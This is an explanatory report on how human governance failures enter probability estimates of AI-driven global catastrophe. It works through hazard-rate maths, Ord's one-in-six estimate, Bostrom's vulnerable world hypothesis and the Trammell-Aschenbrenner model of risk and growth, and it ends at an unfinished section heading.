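# How human governance failure figures in estimates of global catastrophic risk from AI

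## What the estimates measure and what counts as a governance failure

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would seriously harm people across the whole world. Standard examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war and large asteroid impacts. Researchers, forecasters and governments now include artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe as a percentage. Unlike an asteroid impact, nearly every AI catastrophe would depend on people's decisions to build a system, release it, permit it or ignore the danger. A governance failure occurs when those people could have taken a step that made the catastrophe less likely, but did not take it or took it badly. Only some estimates account for such failures, so the same percentage means different things depending on whether they are included.

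### Catastrophic and existential risk

There is no agreed threshold at which a very bad accident becomes a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone and how likely that is, notes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition". The definition Congress wrote into US law in 2022, published in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but it sets no minimum number of deaths.

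SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The threshold was a legislative choice, and an earlier version before the California Assembly set it at 100 people instead of 50. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. That threshold is more than ten million times higher than California's threshold for deaths or injuries.

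Existential risk is narrower than global catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord and defines it as the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count a permanent dystopia as existential even though people survive it. Congress confined "existential risk" to extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first tries the same definition and then rejects it, starting from the point that humanity's extinction is inevitable in the long run.

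Researchers also disagree about whether the catastrophe has to be a single event. Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as one decisive moment. Kasirzadeh also proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller AI-driven disruptions wear down institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. This distinction changes what an estimate counts. California's single-incident wording would miss most of the accumulative route, and so would a forecasting question about mass death within five years, unless the final collapse were that fast.

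### What a percentage states

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh lists four uses: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A percentage for AI catastrophe is a risk in the sense of a probability. Governance failure is a risk in the sense of a cause, or more exactly a risk factor, which is a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe. It would be a mistake to add the two together as separate dangers, because governance failure causes harm through some other event, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon.

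Three ideas from probability theory recur in everything that follows.

- A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) for how likely an event is: a fair die has a probability of 1/6 of showing a six.
- A *conditional probability* is the probability of an event if something else holds: if the die shows an even number, the probability that it is a six rises to 1/3.
- A *hazard rate* is the probability of an event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet: if 2% of the light bulbs still working fail each month, the hazard rate is 2% a month.

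A percentage estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, held by one person or averaged over a group, because no one can check it by repeated trials as they could with dice. *Conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe under a stated condition, for example that governments add no new safeguards.

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is definite only if it specifies the event, the period and the conditions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median "superforecaster", a person with a good record on short-range questions, gave 9% and 1%. Changing only the event, from catastrophe to extinction, lowered the median by a factor of about three for the experts and nine for the superforecasters. The period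 matters even more. For catastrophe from AI alone, the tournament's AI experts gave medians of 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100.

A hazard rate makes estimates over different periods comparable. If the rate $h$ is the same every year, the probability of at least one catastrophe in $n$ years is

$$P = 1-(1-h)^n, \quad\text{so}\quad h = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}.$$

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* applies this formula to the tournament's extinction forecasts, with $n = 78$ for the years 2023 to 2100. The experts' 6% forecast becomes about 0.08% a year, or roughly 1 in 1,260.

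The formula assumes a constant rate, but the AI experts' medians imply rates of about 0.04% a year up to 2030, 0.24% a year from then to 2050, and 0.15% a year for the rest of the century. These figures are rough, because the forecaster with the median estimate for 2030 may not be the one with the median estimate for 2100. Still, the sixfold rise and later fall by a third suggest that the experts expected something to change, which could be the technology, the way people handle it, or both. The conditions help distinguish between these explanations, which the medians alone cannot do.

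### What counts as a failure

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a widely cited starting point. For this database, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them into 24 groups. One group is "governance failure", which they define as "inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms that fail to keep pace with AI development", so that nobody can manage the risks properly. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the same definition verbatim and applies it to a corporate statement that AI has outpaced the frameworks meant to govern it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) had already described governance as lagging behind the technology.

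Defining governance failure as oversight that doesn't keep pace with AI describes the situation fairly, but it measures governance against the speed of AI rather than against what anyone could have done. A parliament could pass a sound law in eight months, faster than any comparable law before it, and a new kind of system could make that law obsolete in six months. Oversight would not have kept pace, but it would be hard to say who failed. A regulator could also issue its rule on time but let the industry write it. Oversight would then have kept pace without reducing the danger.

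Both cases lack a comparison. Calling something a failure implies that a better action was available and would have lowered the risk. The rest of this report therefore uses "governance failure" to mean that a developer, regulator, state or international body does not take, or carries out badly, a feasible action that would have lowered the risk. Whether anyone can put a probability on such a failure is a separate question.

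What counts as a governance failure depends largely on what "feasible" means, and people can define it broadly or narrowly. Almost every unbanned danger is somebody's failure if it means "technically possible", but there are hardly any failures if it means "politically certain to pass", since whatever did not happen evidently lacked the votes. The measures sought in the 2023 paper are "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines", a standard somewhere between the two. Probably no definition is neutral, but an analyst can at least name the action, the date, and what the people responsible knew at that date, so that critics have specific claims to dispute.

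### Who fails, and how

A developer's governance failures are organisational. Hendrycks and colleagues give the examples of a company that neglects safety research or suppresses its staff's concerns. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written from the viewpoint of auditors, makes the stronger claim that missing processes are the main cause of real incidents. In its account, systems discriminate because no process required a fairness check before deployment, not because bias is unsolvable. That claim is based on audit experience, not a count of incidents, and discrimination is much less severe than a global catastrophe. But the same mechanism applies to catastrophic risk, because a test that would have caught a dangerous capability doesn't help if nobody is responsible for running it.

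A regulator, meaning an agency that applies rules to developers, can fail by doing too little. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes two other failures. One is regulatory capture, in which a concentrated industry lobbies, hires former officials and shapes the wording of the rules. The other is the reverse case, in which the regulator is itself the threat. The paper also treats gaming of metrics as the most important structural weakness of the scheme it proposes. Once regulators judge laboratories by risk scores, the laboratories have a reason to improve the scores without reducing the danger.

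A national government makes laws, funds agencies, signs treaties and runs military and intelligence services. It can leave AI developers unregulated, or attract them with weak rules and become what *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calls a regulatory haven. It can also create the danger directly. The legal definitions do not fully cover this last case, because California's legislature excluded lawful activity of the federal government from "catastrophic risk".

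International bodies depend on the powers that states give them, so many of their failures begin with their members. But they can also fail through their own decisions. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a project that collects historical cases to test simulations of AI policy, includes the World Health Organization's delay in declaring an Ebola emergency, which it had the power to declare sooner.

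At any of these levels, the failure may be inaction, a bad action, or a rule that nobody enforces. California's SB 53 helps show the differences. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and it sets civil penalties for violations. Passing no such law would have been inaction. The law would be a bad action if its design left out the models that turned out to be dangerous. It covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and the legislature conceded that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The law would be an unenforced rule if developers didn't report incidents and no official ever sought a penalty, and California would then have about as much protection as before.

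The right remedy depends on why governance failed. Le and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires domestic computing providers to report large AI training runs. If developers can move their training abroad, raising domestic penalties would help little, because the rule doesn't cover foreign providers. Reporting agreements with other countries would address that gap.

It is hard to identify which safeguard failed, even after an accident. Le and colleagues compared the weak link named by an official inquiry with the label from their own coding scheme for eight historical cases, and the two agreed in four. For the Fukushima nuclear accident, the inquiry named enforcement, their scheme gave poor resilience, and a language model shown only the neutral facts chose verification. This is only an illustration, because eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate and language models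 had produced some of the project's labels. But if investigators still disagree about which safeguard failed years after an accident, forecasters are unlikely to do better in advance.

### Where human action sits in an estimate

The conditions attached to a risk estimate can leave out human action. This is reasonable for some dangers. *Extinction of the human species* groups together the risks that are "broadly unrelated to human activity", and the chance that an asteroid is on its way to Earth does not depend on who runs the space agencies, although the chance of deflecting it does. Leaving out human action is much harder to defend for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues identify four sources of catastrophe. Three of them (malicious use, competitive races and organisational accidents) are forms of human conduct, and only the fourth, loss of control over the AI itself, is mainly technical.

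An estimate can also average over human action without mentioning it. A forecaster who gives a chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, with no scenario attached, has to weigh futures in which governments act well and futures in which they do not, then combine them into one figure. The official US estimates could do the same. Congress asked for expert estimates of cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. It specified the period and, loosely, the event, but not what the experts should assume about policy in the meantime.

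Written out, the averaging looks like this. Let $C$ be a catastrophe, and suppose the *governance state*, meaning the quality of governance over the period, is either adequate ($A$) or failing ($F$). Then

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid F)\,P(F),$$

where $P(C \mid A)$ is the conditional risk under adequate governance. Take two forecasters with invented numbers. One believes the risk is 2% under adequate governance and 12% under failing governance, and thinks failure 60% likely. Her total is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%. The other believes the risk is 8% whatever governments do. Both report 8%. On the first view better governance could be worth an enormous effort, and on the second it is worth nothing, but the published figure is the same.

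The remaining option is to state human action as a condition of the estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this by asking experts about a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no AI-specific safeguards. This approach reveals both the 2% and the 12%, but "adequate governance" may mean a reporting rule to one expert and a worldwide licensing system to another. The gap between the two figures is also not necessarily the effect of governance, since a world in which AI is easy to control may also be one in which it is easy to regulate.

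The same percentage can come from an estimate that leaves human action out, one that implicitly averages over it, or one that is explicitly conditional on it. Which of these can help a developer or a government decide what to do?

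## Models with a fixed rate of catastrophe

The simplest way to leave human action out of an estimate is to fix the hazard rate. A fixed-rate model contains one number, $r$, the rate of catastrophe per year, and that number stays the same whoever governs and whatever they do. The probability of surviving $T$ years is then

$$S(T) = e^{-rT},$$

and the probability of a catastrophe within that time is $1 - e^{-rT}$. This is the continuous version of the year-by-year formula in the previous section, and at low rates the two give almost the same answer.

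If the rate is 0.2% a year, $rT$ is 0.1 over 50 years. The chance of survival is then $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. The chance of catastrophe rises to 18.1% over a century and 86.5% over a thousand years.

In this model, a civilisation that has already lasted 300 years has the same chance of lasting another 50 as one that starts today, because the rate of catastrophe doesn't change when people learn, pass laws or get careless. That assumption is reasonable for asteroid impacts, but odd for risks that depend on companies and parliaments.

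### A bound from 200,000 years of survival

The model works best on natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) wanted to know how likely natural causes are to wipe out humanity in any given year. They had no past human extinctions to count, and a list of known hazards might leave out unknown ones. So they asked how probable it is that *Homo sapiens* would survive for at least 200,000 years, as it has, at different extinction rates.

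Ord explains the idea with round numbers in an interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). If the natural risk were 1% a century, humanity's chance of surviving the 2,000 centuries it has survived would be 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly lower than 1% a century.

The exact bound depends on how lucky we are willing to assume humanity has been to survive this long, and on which date we use for its origin. The table gives the highest yearly extinction probability consistent with each set of assumptions.

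| Length of the record | If the run had a 1 in 10 chance | If it had a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (a fossil in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

One objection is that only a species that has survived long enough to invent science can date its own fossils, so perhaps every such species finds a long record, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long it takes to become a scientific observer. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that survived to invent science would mostly have done so early, and would find a short record. In their simplest model, the bias therefore always changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. It becomes serious only if science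 takes close to 200,000 years to develop, with almost no chance of arriving sooner. They find that implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa made symbolic art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread elsewhere.

The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so it doesn't apply to AI. Humanity's long survival is strong evidence about asteroids but almost none about a technology that people have only just built, because if the rate of extinction can vary, the survival record limits only its average over the whole 200,000 years. A constant rate of 1 in 87,000 per year gives humanity a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. A rate of zero for 199,990 years, followed by ten years with a 21% chance of extinction in each, gives about the same chance.

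Asteroids also fit the model because new knowledge has lowered the estimated risk without any change in the asteroids' paths. Ord puts the chance of an asteroid at least 10 km across hitting the Earth at about one in 1.5 million in an average century, but at most one in 150 million in the next century, because astronomers have found the large near-Earth asteroids and plotted their orbits. No existing method can deflect objects that large either, so there is little a government could do well or badly, apart from preparing for the aftermath.

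In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord distinguishes these two kinds of change in climate risk. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the danger itself. Better research on how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide lowered only the estimate of the danger, because the physics had not changed. A fixed-rate model can incorporate such research by revising $r$, but it cannot represent a change in the danger itself, which is what a regulator of AI wants to know about.

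President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Kennedy's odds would make that year's extinction risk more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds are one participant's guess. But the danger rose and fell within weeks depending on what two governments did, so it had no fixed yearly rate.

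### Constant risk and the time of perils

Philosophers also use constant rates to ask how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that, across many models, high risk weakens the case for reducing it. Vanderbilt University's article on his work, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), says that people who give high estimates, such as a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, commonly assume that higher risk makes reducing it more valuable.

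In his simple model, the value of reducing risk does not depend on the current level of risk at all, as Thorstad shows. That sounds wrong, but a short calculation produces it. Let each century that humanity survives be worth $v$, and let the risk in every century be $r$. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and everything after it is

$$v + v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{r}.$$

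Now suppose that some effort cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of survival rises by $fr$, so the gain is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The $r$ cancels because a higher risk makes the effort more likely to save humanity, but also means that humanity, once saved, doesn't last as long. Even eliminating this century's risk ($f = 1$) is worth only one century of human life. That may be a great deal, but it is far less than the astronomical values people sometimes claim for work on existential risk.

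The calculation assumes that the benefit ends with the century, but laws and institutions can outlast the people who set them up. If an effort halves the risk in every century, the expected value rises by $v/r$. At a risk of 20% a century, this gain equals the value of five centuries, ten times the gain from halving this century's risk alone. At a risk of 2%, it equals the value of fifty. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether a reform lasts, and greater pessimism about risk makes the gain from a lasting reform smaller, in line with Thorstad's argument.

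People who think that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable can avoid the result by assuming that the rate will fall. The "time of perils" hypothesis is the view that existential risk is unusually high now but will fall. *Time of perils*, a reference entry on the idea, reports Carl Shulman's argument that the rate probably approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, in part because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.

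If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $2{,}000fv$, instead of the $fv$ it is worth when the risk stays constant, because survivors can expect a future of about 10,000 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value drops to about $270fv$, since humanity would still have to survive nine more centuries at 20% risk. The value therefore depends on how soon the risk falls and how low it goes, and Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect such a quick and deep fall.

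For AI, a falling rate is hard to justify without saying something about governance. Protection from volcanoes doesn't help against a system that people have built and lost control of. Ord's own account of the dangerous period, which he calls the Precipice, has it end either in disaster or because "we get our act together and we lower these risks". On that view the low rate in later centuries is something people have to bring about. A model that simply enters it as a schedule has assumed that governance will succeed, and has also assumed the date. (Models that split the danger into state risk, from remaining in a dangerous condition, and transition risk, from passing through a change, are one attempt to do better.)

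### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ties the risk of catastrophe to each invention rather than each year. He pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

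This resembles a fixed-rate model, with draws in place of years, except that Bostrom's hypothesis makes catastrophe depend on the condition of civilisation. If each draw had a one in a thousand chance of being black, a hundred draws would give a 9.5% chance of at least one black ball, though Bostrom doesn't put a number on the chance per draw. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

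The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

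The first two are descriptions of a governance state, which means that governance already helps decide whether a dangerous draw is fatal. Roughly,

$$P(\text{devastation}) \approx P(\text{black ball}) \times P(\text{default condition persists} \mid \text{black ball}).$$

If the chance of drawing a black ball this century were 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of devastation would be 27% with a 90% chance that the default condition persists and 15% with a 50% chance, even though the urn's contents are the same in both cases.

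The role of governance depends on the invention. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and society lacks the ability to stop a few destructive people. In "safe first strike", powerful states have strong incentives to attack and lack a way to resolve their conflict. He also allows for purely accidental disasters, in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the harm. Such a disaster may involve no governance failure, because everyone could have taken every precaution that seemed worthwhile at the time.

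Remaining in the default condition is not automatically a governance failure either. Bostrom says that leaving it might take unprecedented policing or global governance, possibly including real-time worldwide surveillance. If governments had no feasible way to do that, or only ways that were dangerous in themselves, the world would be vulnerable without anyone having failed, but someone would have failed if a modest licensing rule had been enough. Bostrom discusses both cases, and suggests that background checks and limits on laboratory equipment could protect against some biological dangers without general surveillance.

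### The average inside a single number

The urn has only two governance states, and the same reasoning extends to as many as one likes. If $g$ stands for a governance state, the total probability of catastrophe is

$$P(C) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(C \mid g).$$

The previous section used a two-state model to show that forecasters with opposite views of governance can publish the same number. Forecasters can also publish very different numbers even when they agree completely about how dangerous AI is in each state.

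Suppose both think that the risk is 4% under adequate governance and 18% under failing governance. (The numbers are invented.) The first thinks that governance has a 20% chance of failing and the second thinks 80%:

| | Chance of failing governance | Calculation | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 18% | 6.8% |
| Second forecaster | 80% | 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 18% | 15.2% |

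The two forecasters agree on how hard AI systems are to control, though anyone who saw only 6.8% and 15.2% would probably conclude that the second thinks it is harder. They disagree only about politics, so discussing the technical evidence would not bring them closer. They should be discussing legislatures, treaties and company boards instead.

If someone could guarantee adequate governance, and if the 14-point gap between the states really is the effect of governance, the first forecaster's risk estimate would fall by 2.8 points and the second's by 11.2. Turning either published figure into a constant hazard rate makes the role of governance even harder to see. The 15.2% becomes a single $r$, which looks like a property of the technology, although most of it comes from the forecaster's judgement about how well people will govern it.

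### Ord's one in six

The best-known real figures come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, far above nuclear war (one in a thousand) or asteroids and comets (one in a million). He derived the AI figure from a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future.

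Ord made these estimates allowing for how people will respond, as he says in the book and explains at more length in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues. He says there that the one in six is "not a business as usual estimate". If humanity carries on mostly ignoring the risks, his best guess is about one in three. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, of which people will probably remove one. He thinks that with a really good effort they could remove more or less both, so he suggests that one in three might be the better headline figure for how much is at stake.

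So expected human action halves his estimate, but how he distributes his belief over governance states is not clear from this. If the only two states were carrying on as now, with a risk of one in three, and an excellent response, with a risk near zero, then an estimate of one in six would mean that he gives each a 50% chance. But he might equally be nearly certain of a middling response that leaves a risk of one in six. Better evidence about governments would change these two beliefs in different ways.

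Ord's one in three is a total for all risks, and he gives no separate AI figure for business as usual in the interview, so it doesn't support doubling his AI figure from one in ten to one in five. He names AI and engineered pandemics as his two highest risks when he explains why he expects people to react, so a good part of the reduction may come from them, but AI's share of it is unknown.

Ord chose not to make business as usual his main estimate because he finds it hard to define. It could mean that effort stays at today's level or that it keeps growing along its present trend, and the difference between the two grows over a century. He instead uses an ordinary probability, his best guess at what will happen, which avoids that problem but requires him to guess whether people will take the advice in his book.

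Ord had expected near misses and visible dangers to prompt people to act. Covid was not an existential threat, but it was very visible, and he says in a later talk that the unity it produced lasted only a few months before people divided along political lines. Many people in biosecurity had expected a burst of spending on defences against future pandemics, followed by neglect. He reports that even the burst never came, and that spending was weak in Britain and worse in the United States. However, scientists produced several vaccines within a year, and action on the climate had lowered emissions. The record is mixed, but the weak spending on preparedness is a reason to put more weight on the one-in-three estimate. The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a later podcast interview, still introduces his estimate as roughly one in six.

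Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a topic, and adds that it is unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes misuse of AI by people who remain in control of it. The factor of three is larger than the factor of two that Ord attributes to human response. But if he is wrong about the technology, both totals are probably off in the same direction, so the ratio between them could be more reliable than either total.

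### What a fixed rate is still good for

A fixed rate is often the right model for natural hazards, and it provides a baseline for checking other claims. If someone claims that a natural disease has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing human extinction, then, given humanity's survival record, modern conditions must have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they used to be, and perhaps 870 times. The claim might still be true, since air travel spreads infections, but anyone who makes it has to explain the increase.

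Fixed rates also help check whether a belief makes sense over a long period. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. Anyone who accepts that risk estimate and also expects humanity to exist in the year 3000 must believe that the rate will fall, and should be able to explain why.

Even for AI, a constant rate may be good enough over a few years in which neither the technology nor the rules are likely to change much, although few recent years have been like that. It is safer to give each governance state its own rate, $r_g$, so that the probability of surviving $T$ years in that state is $e^{-r_gT}$. If the two forecasters' 4% and 18% referred to a period of 50 years, the rates would be about 0.08% a year under adequate governance and 0.40% under failing governance. The model then needs a rule for how the world moves from one state to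 the other, and it represents the effects of policy through that rule.

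## Models in which policy changes the rate

A policy-dependent model replaces the fixed rate with a formula that includes people's choices. The best-known one comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. The paper examines whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely in the long run. In the model, the hazard rate depends on how advanced technology is and how much consumption society gives up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress usually lowers the total risk, provided that governments respond sensibly.

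### Risk from having a technology and risk from getting it

State risk is the danger of being at a certain level of technology, and it lasts as long as that level does. Nuclear arsenals create state risk because a war could start in any year they exist. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new level. A laboratory takes this risk when it first switches on an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

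Suppose there is only state risk. Let $A$ be the level of technology, $\dot A$ the speed at which it rises, and $\delta(A)$ the hazard rate at that level. Cumulative risk, $X$, is the hazard rate added up over all future years, and the probability of surviving for ever is $e^{-X}$. The time spent at each level is shorter when progress is faster, so

$$X=\int \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

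A level with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year adds 0.1 to $X$ if it lasts 20 years, but only 0.05 if society gets through it in ten. In this simple model, faster progress cannot raise the total, because although it may bring dangerous technologies sooner, it also ends each dangerous period sooner.

Stopping technological development is the worst choice, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

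For transition risk, the paper instead makes the hazard rate proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$, where the exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) measures how much more dangerous advances become when they come quickly. If $\zeta = 1$, each advance carries the same risk at any speed, as with the balls in Bostrom's urn, so acceleration doesn't change the total risk. If $\zeta$ is above 1, two experiments at once are more dangerous than the same two in sequence, so acceleration raises the total. If transition risk is the only kind, stopping advances altogether is the safest option.

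The argument has changed since its first versions, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. Aschenbrenner (2020) modeled a society that divides its research between consumer and safety technology, and found that faster growth raises risk at first but improves the odds of long-run survival. The 2024 paper has technology grow at a given rate, lets a planner choose how much to sacrifice for safety, and treats transition risk separately. According to its abstract, acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds enough danger.

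The newer version is more guarded about speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Growth beyond that rate trades safety for consumption. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, this rate can be finite if advances get more dangerous in quick succession, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The new abstract no longer mentions policy failure, so the 2024 text remains the better source on that subject.

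### What a planner would give up for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides each year how much consumption to sacrifice for safety, which gives the first reason so far to expect later levels of technology to be safer. This can be money spent on detecting pandemics or income lost when a government bans a risky product. The table defines the symbols and gives the values used in their simulation.

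| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Technology level, measured as the most that people could consume | 2 at the start, growing 2% a year |
| $x$ | Share of that potential consumption that people keep; they give up $1-x$ for safety | The planner's choice, from 0 to 1 |
| $C = Ax$ | Actual consumption | Follows from $A$ and $x$ |
| $\bar\delta$ | Overall scale of the danger | 0.00012 |
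| $\alpha$ | How strongly the hazard rate rises with technology | 1 |
| $\beta$ | How strongly the hazard rate falls when $x$ falls | 2 |
| $\gamma$ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer | 1.5 |
| $\rho$ | Rate at which the planner discounts the future | 2% a year |
| $v$ | Value the planner places on the future, if civilisation survives | Follows from the rest |

The hazard rate is

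$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}.$$

With the values in the table, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving $x$ cuts it to a quarter. The paper requires $\beta$ to be larger than $\alpha$. Otherwise people could not lower the hazard rate even by spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

The planner wants the highest total of expected, discounted well-being. In a poor society, she sacrifices nothing, because people need the consumption and the future she would protect is worth less. The hazard rate then rises along with technology. Once society is rich enough, she starts to make sacrifices, and she keeps increasing them until a little more safety is worth exactly what it costs. At that point

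$$C^{1-\gamma}=\beta\,\delta\,v.$$

The left side is the loss from a small proportional cut in consumption, and the right side is the gain from the lower hazard rate. With the values in the table, the equation becomes $\delta = 1/(2v\sqrt{C})$. The value of the future, $v$, rises over time towards a ceiling, so the hazard rate has to fall as consumption grows. It at least halves each time consumption quadruples.

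The hazard rate therefore first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the "environmental Kuznets curve" in economics, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to prioritise clean air.

Survival depends on $\gamma$ being greater than 1. If it is 1 or less, extra consumption stays so attractive that even under a perfect planner the hazard rate never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. The macroeconomic evidence cited for values above 1 comes from how people save and work, and those choices are very different from choices about human extinction.

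A planner also changes the effect of speed on transition risk. Without her, acceleration raises total transition risk whenever $\zeta$ exceeds 1. Once she has begun making sacrifices, a brief acceleration raises it only if $\zeta$ exceeds $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 with the values above. The threshold is higher because faster progress leads her to tighten policy, and because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. According to the paper, that assumption is realistic for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

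### The simulated path

Year 0 of the simulation is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is 2024. The authors chose $\bar\delta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ partly so that the hazard rate would be about 0.1% a year in year 75, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern, and would start to fall around year 100. The chance of surviving for ever from year 75 is about 65%.

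Working through their equations gives a peak hazard rate of roughly 0.18% a year. By year 200 the planner gives up about 71% of potential consumption, and the hazard rate has fallen to 0.11%. People still consume about twice as much as they did at the peak, because technology has grown more than sevenfold. The hazard rate falls so slowly that about nine-tenths of the cumulative risk after 2024 comes after the peak.

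The paper's own example of acceleration is a sudden ten-year leap in technology in year 75. The world skips ten years of risk, so $X$ falls by

$$0.001\int_0^{10}e^{0.02t}\,dt\approx 0.011,$$

and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a small gain from a very large leap.

The planner in this simulation spends nothing on safety until about 2049, so a government that ignored existential risk today would be following the optimal policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature potentially unappealing and attribute it to the shape of the hazard function. With a slightly different shape, spending starts while risk is still rising, and the long-run results stay the same. Because the timing of spending depends on that shape, the simulation can't be used to judge whether present neglect is a failure.

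Under the optimal policy, the planner accepts a 35% chance of catastrophe because she discounts the future and values consumption now. She forgoes some feasible safety measures, so even this policy includes governance failures. A reader who thinks her discount rate is too high will count more of her choices as failures.

### When the planner is late or mistaken

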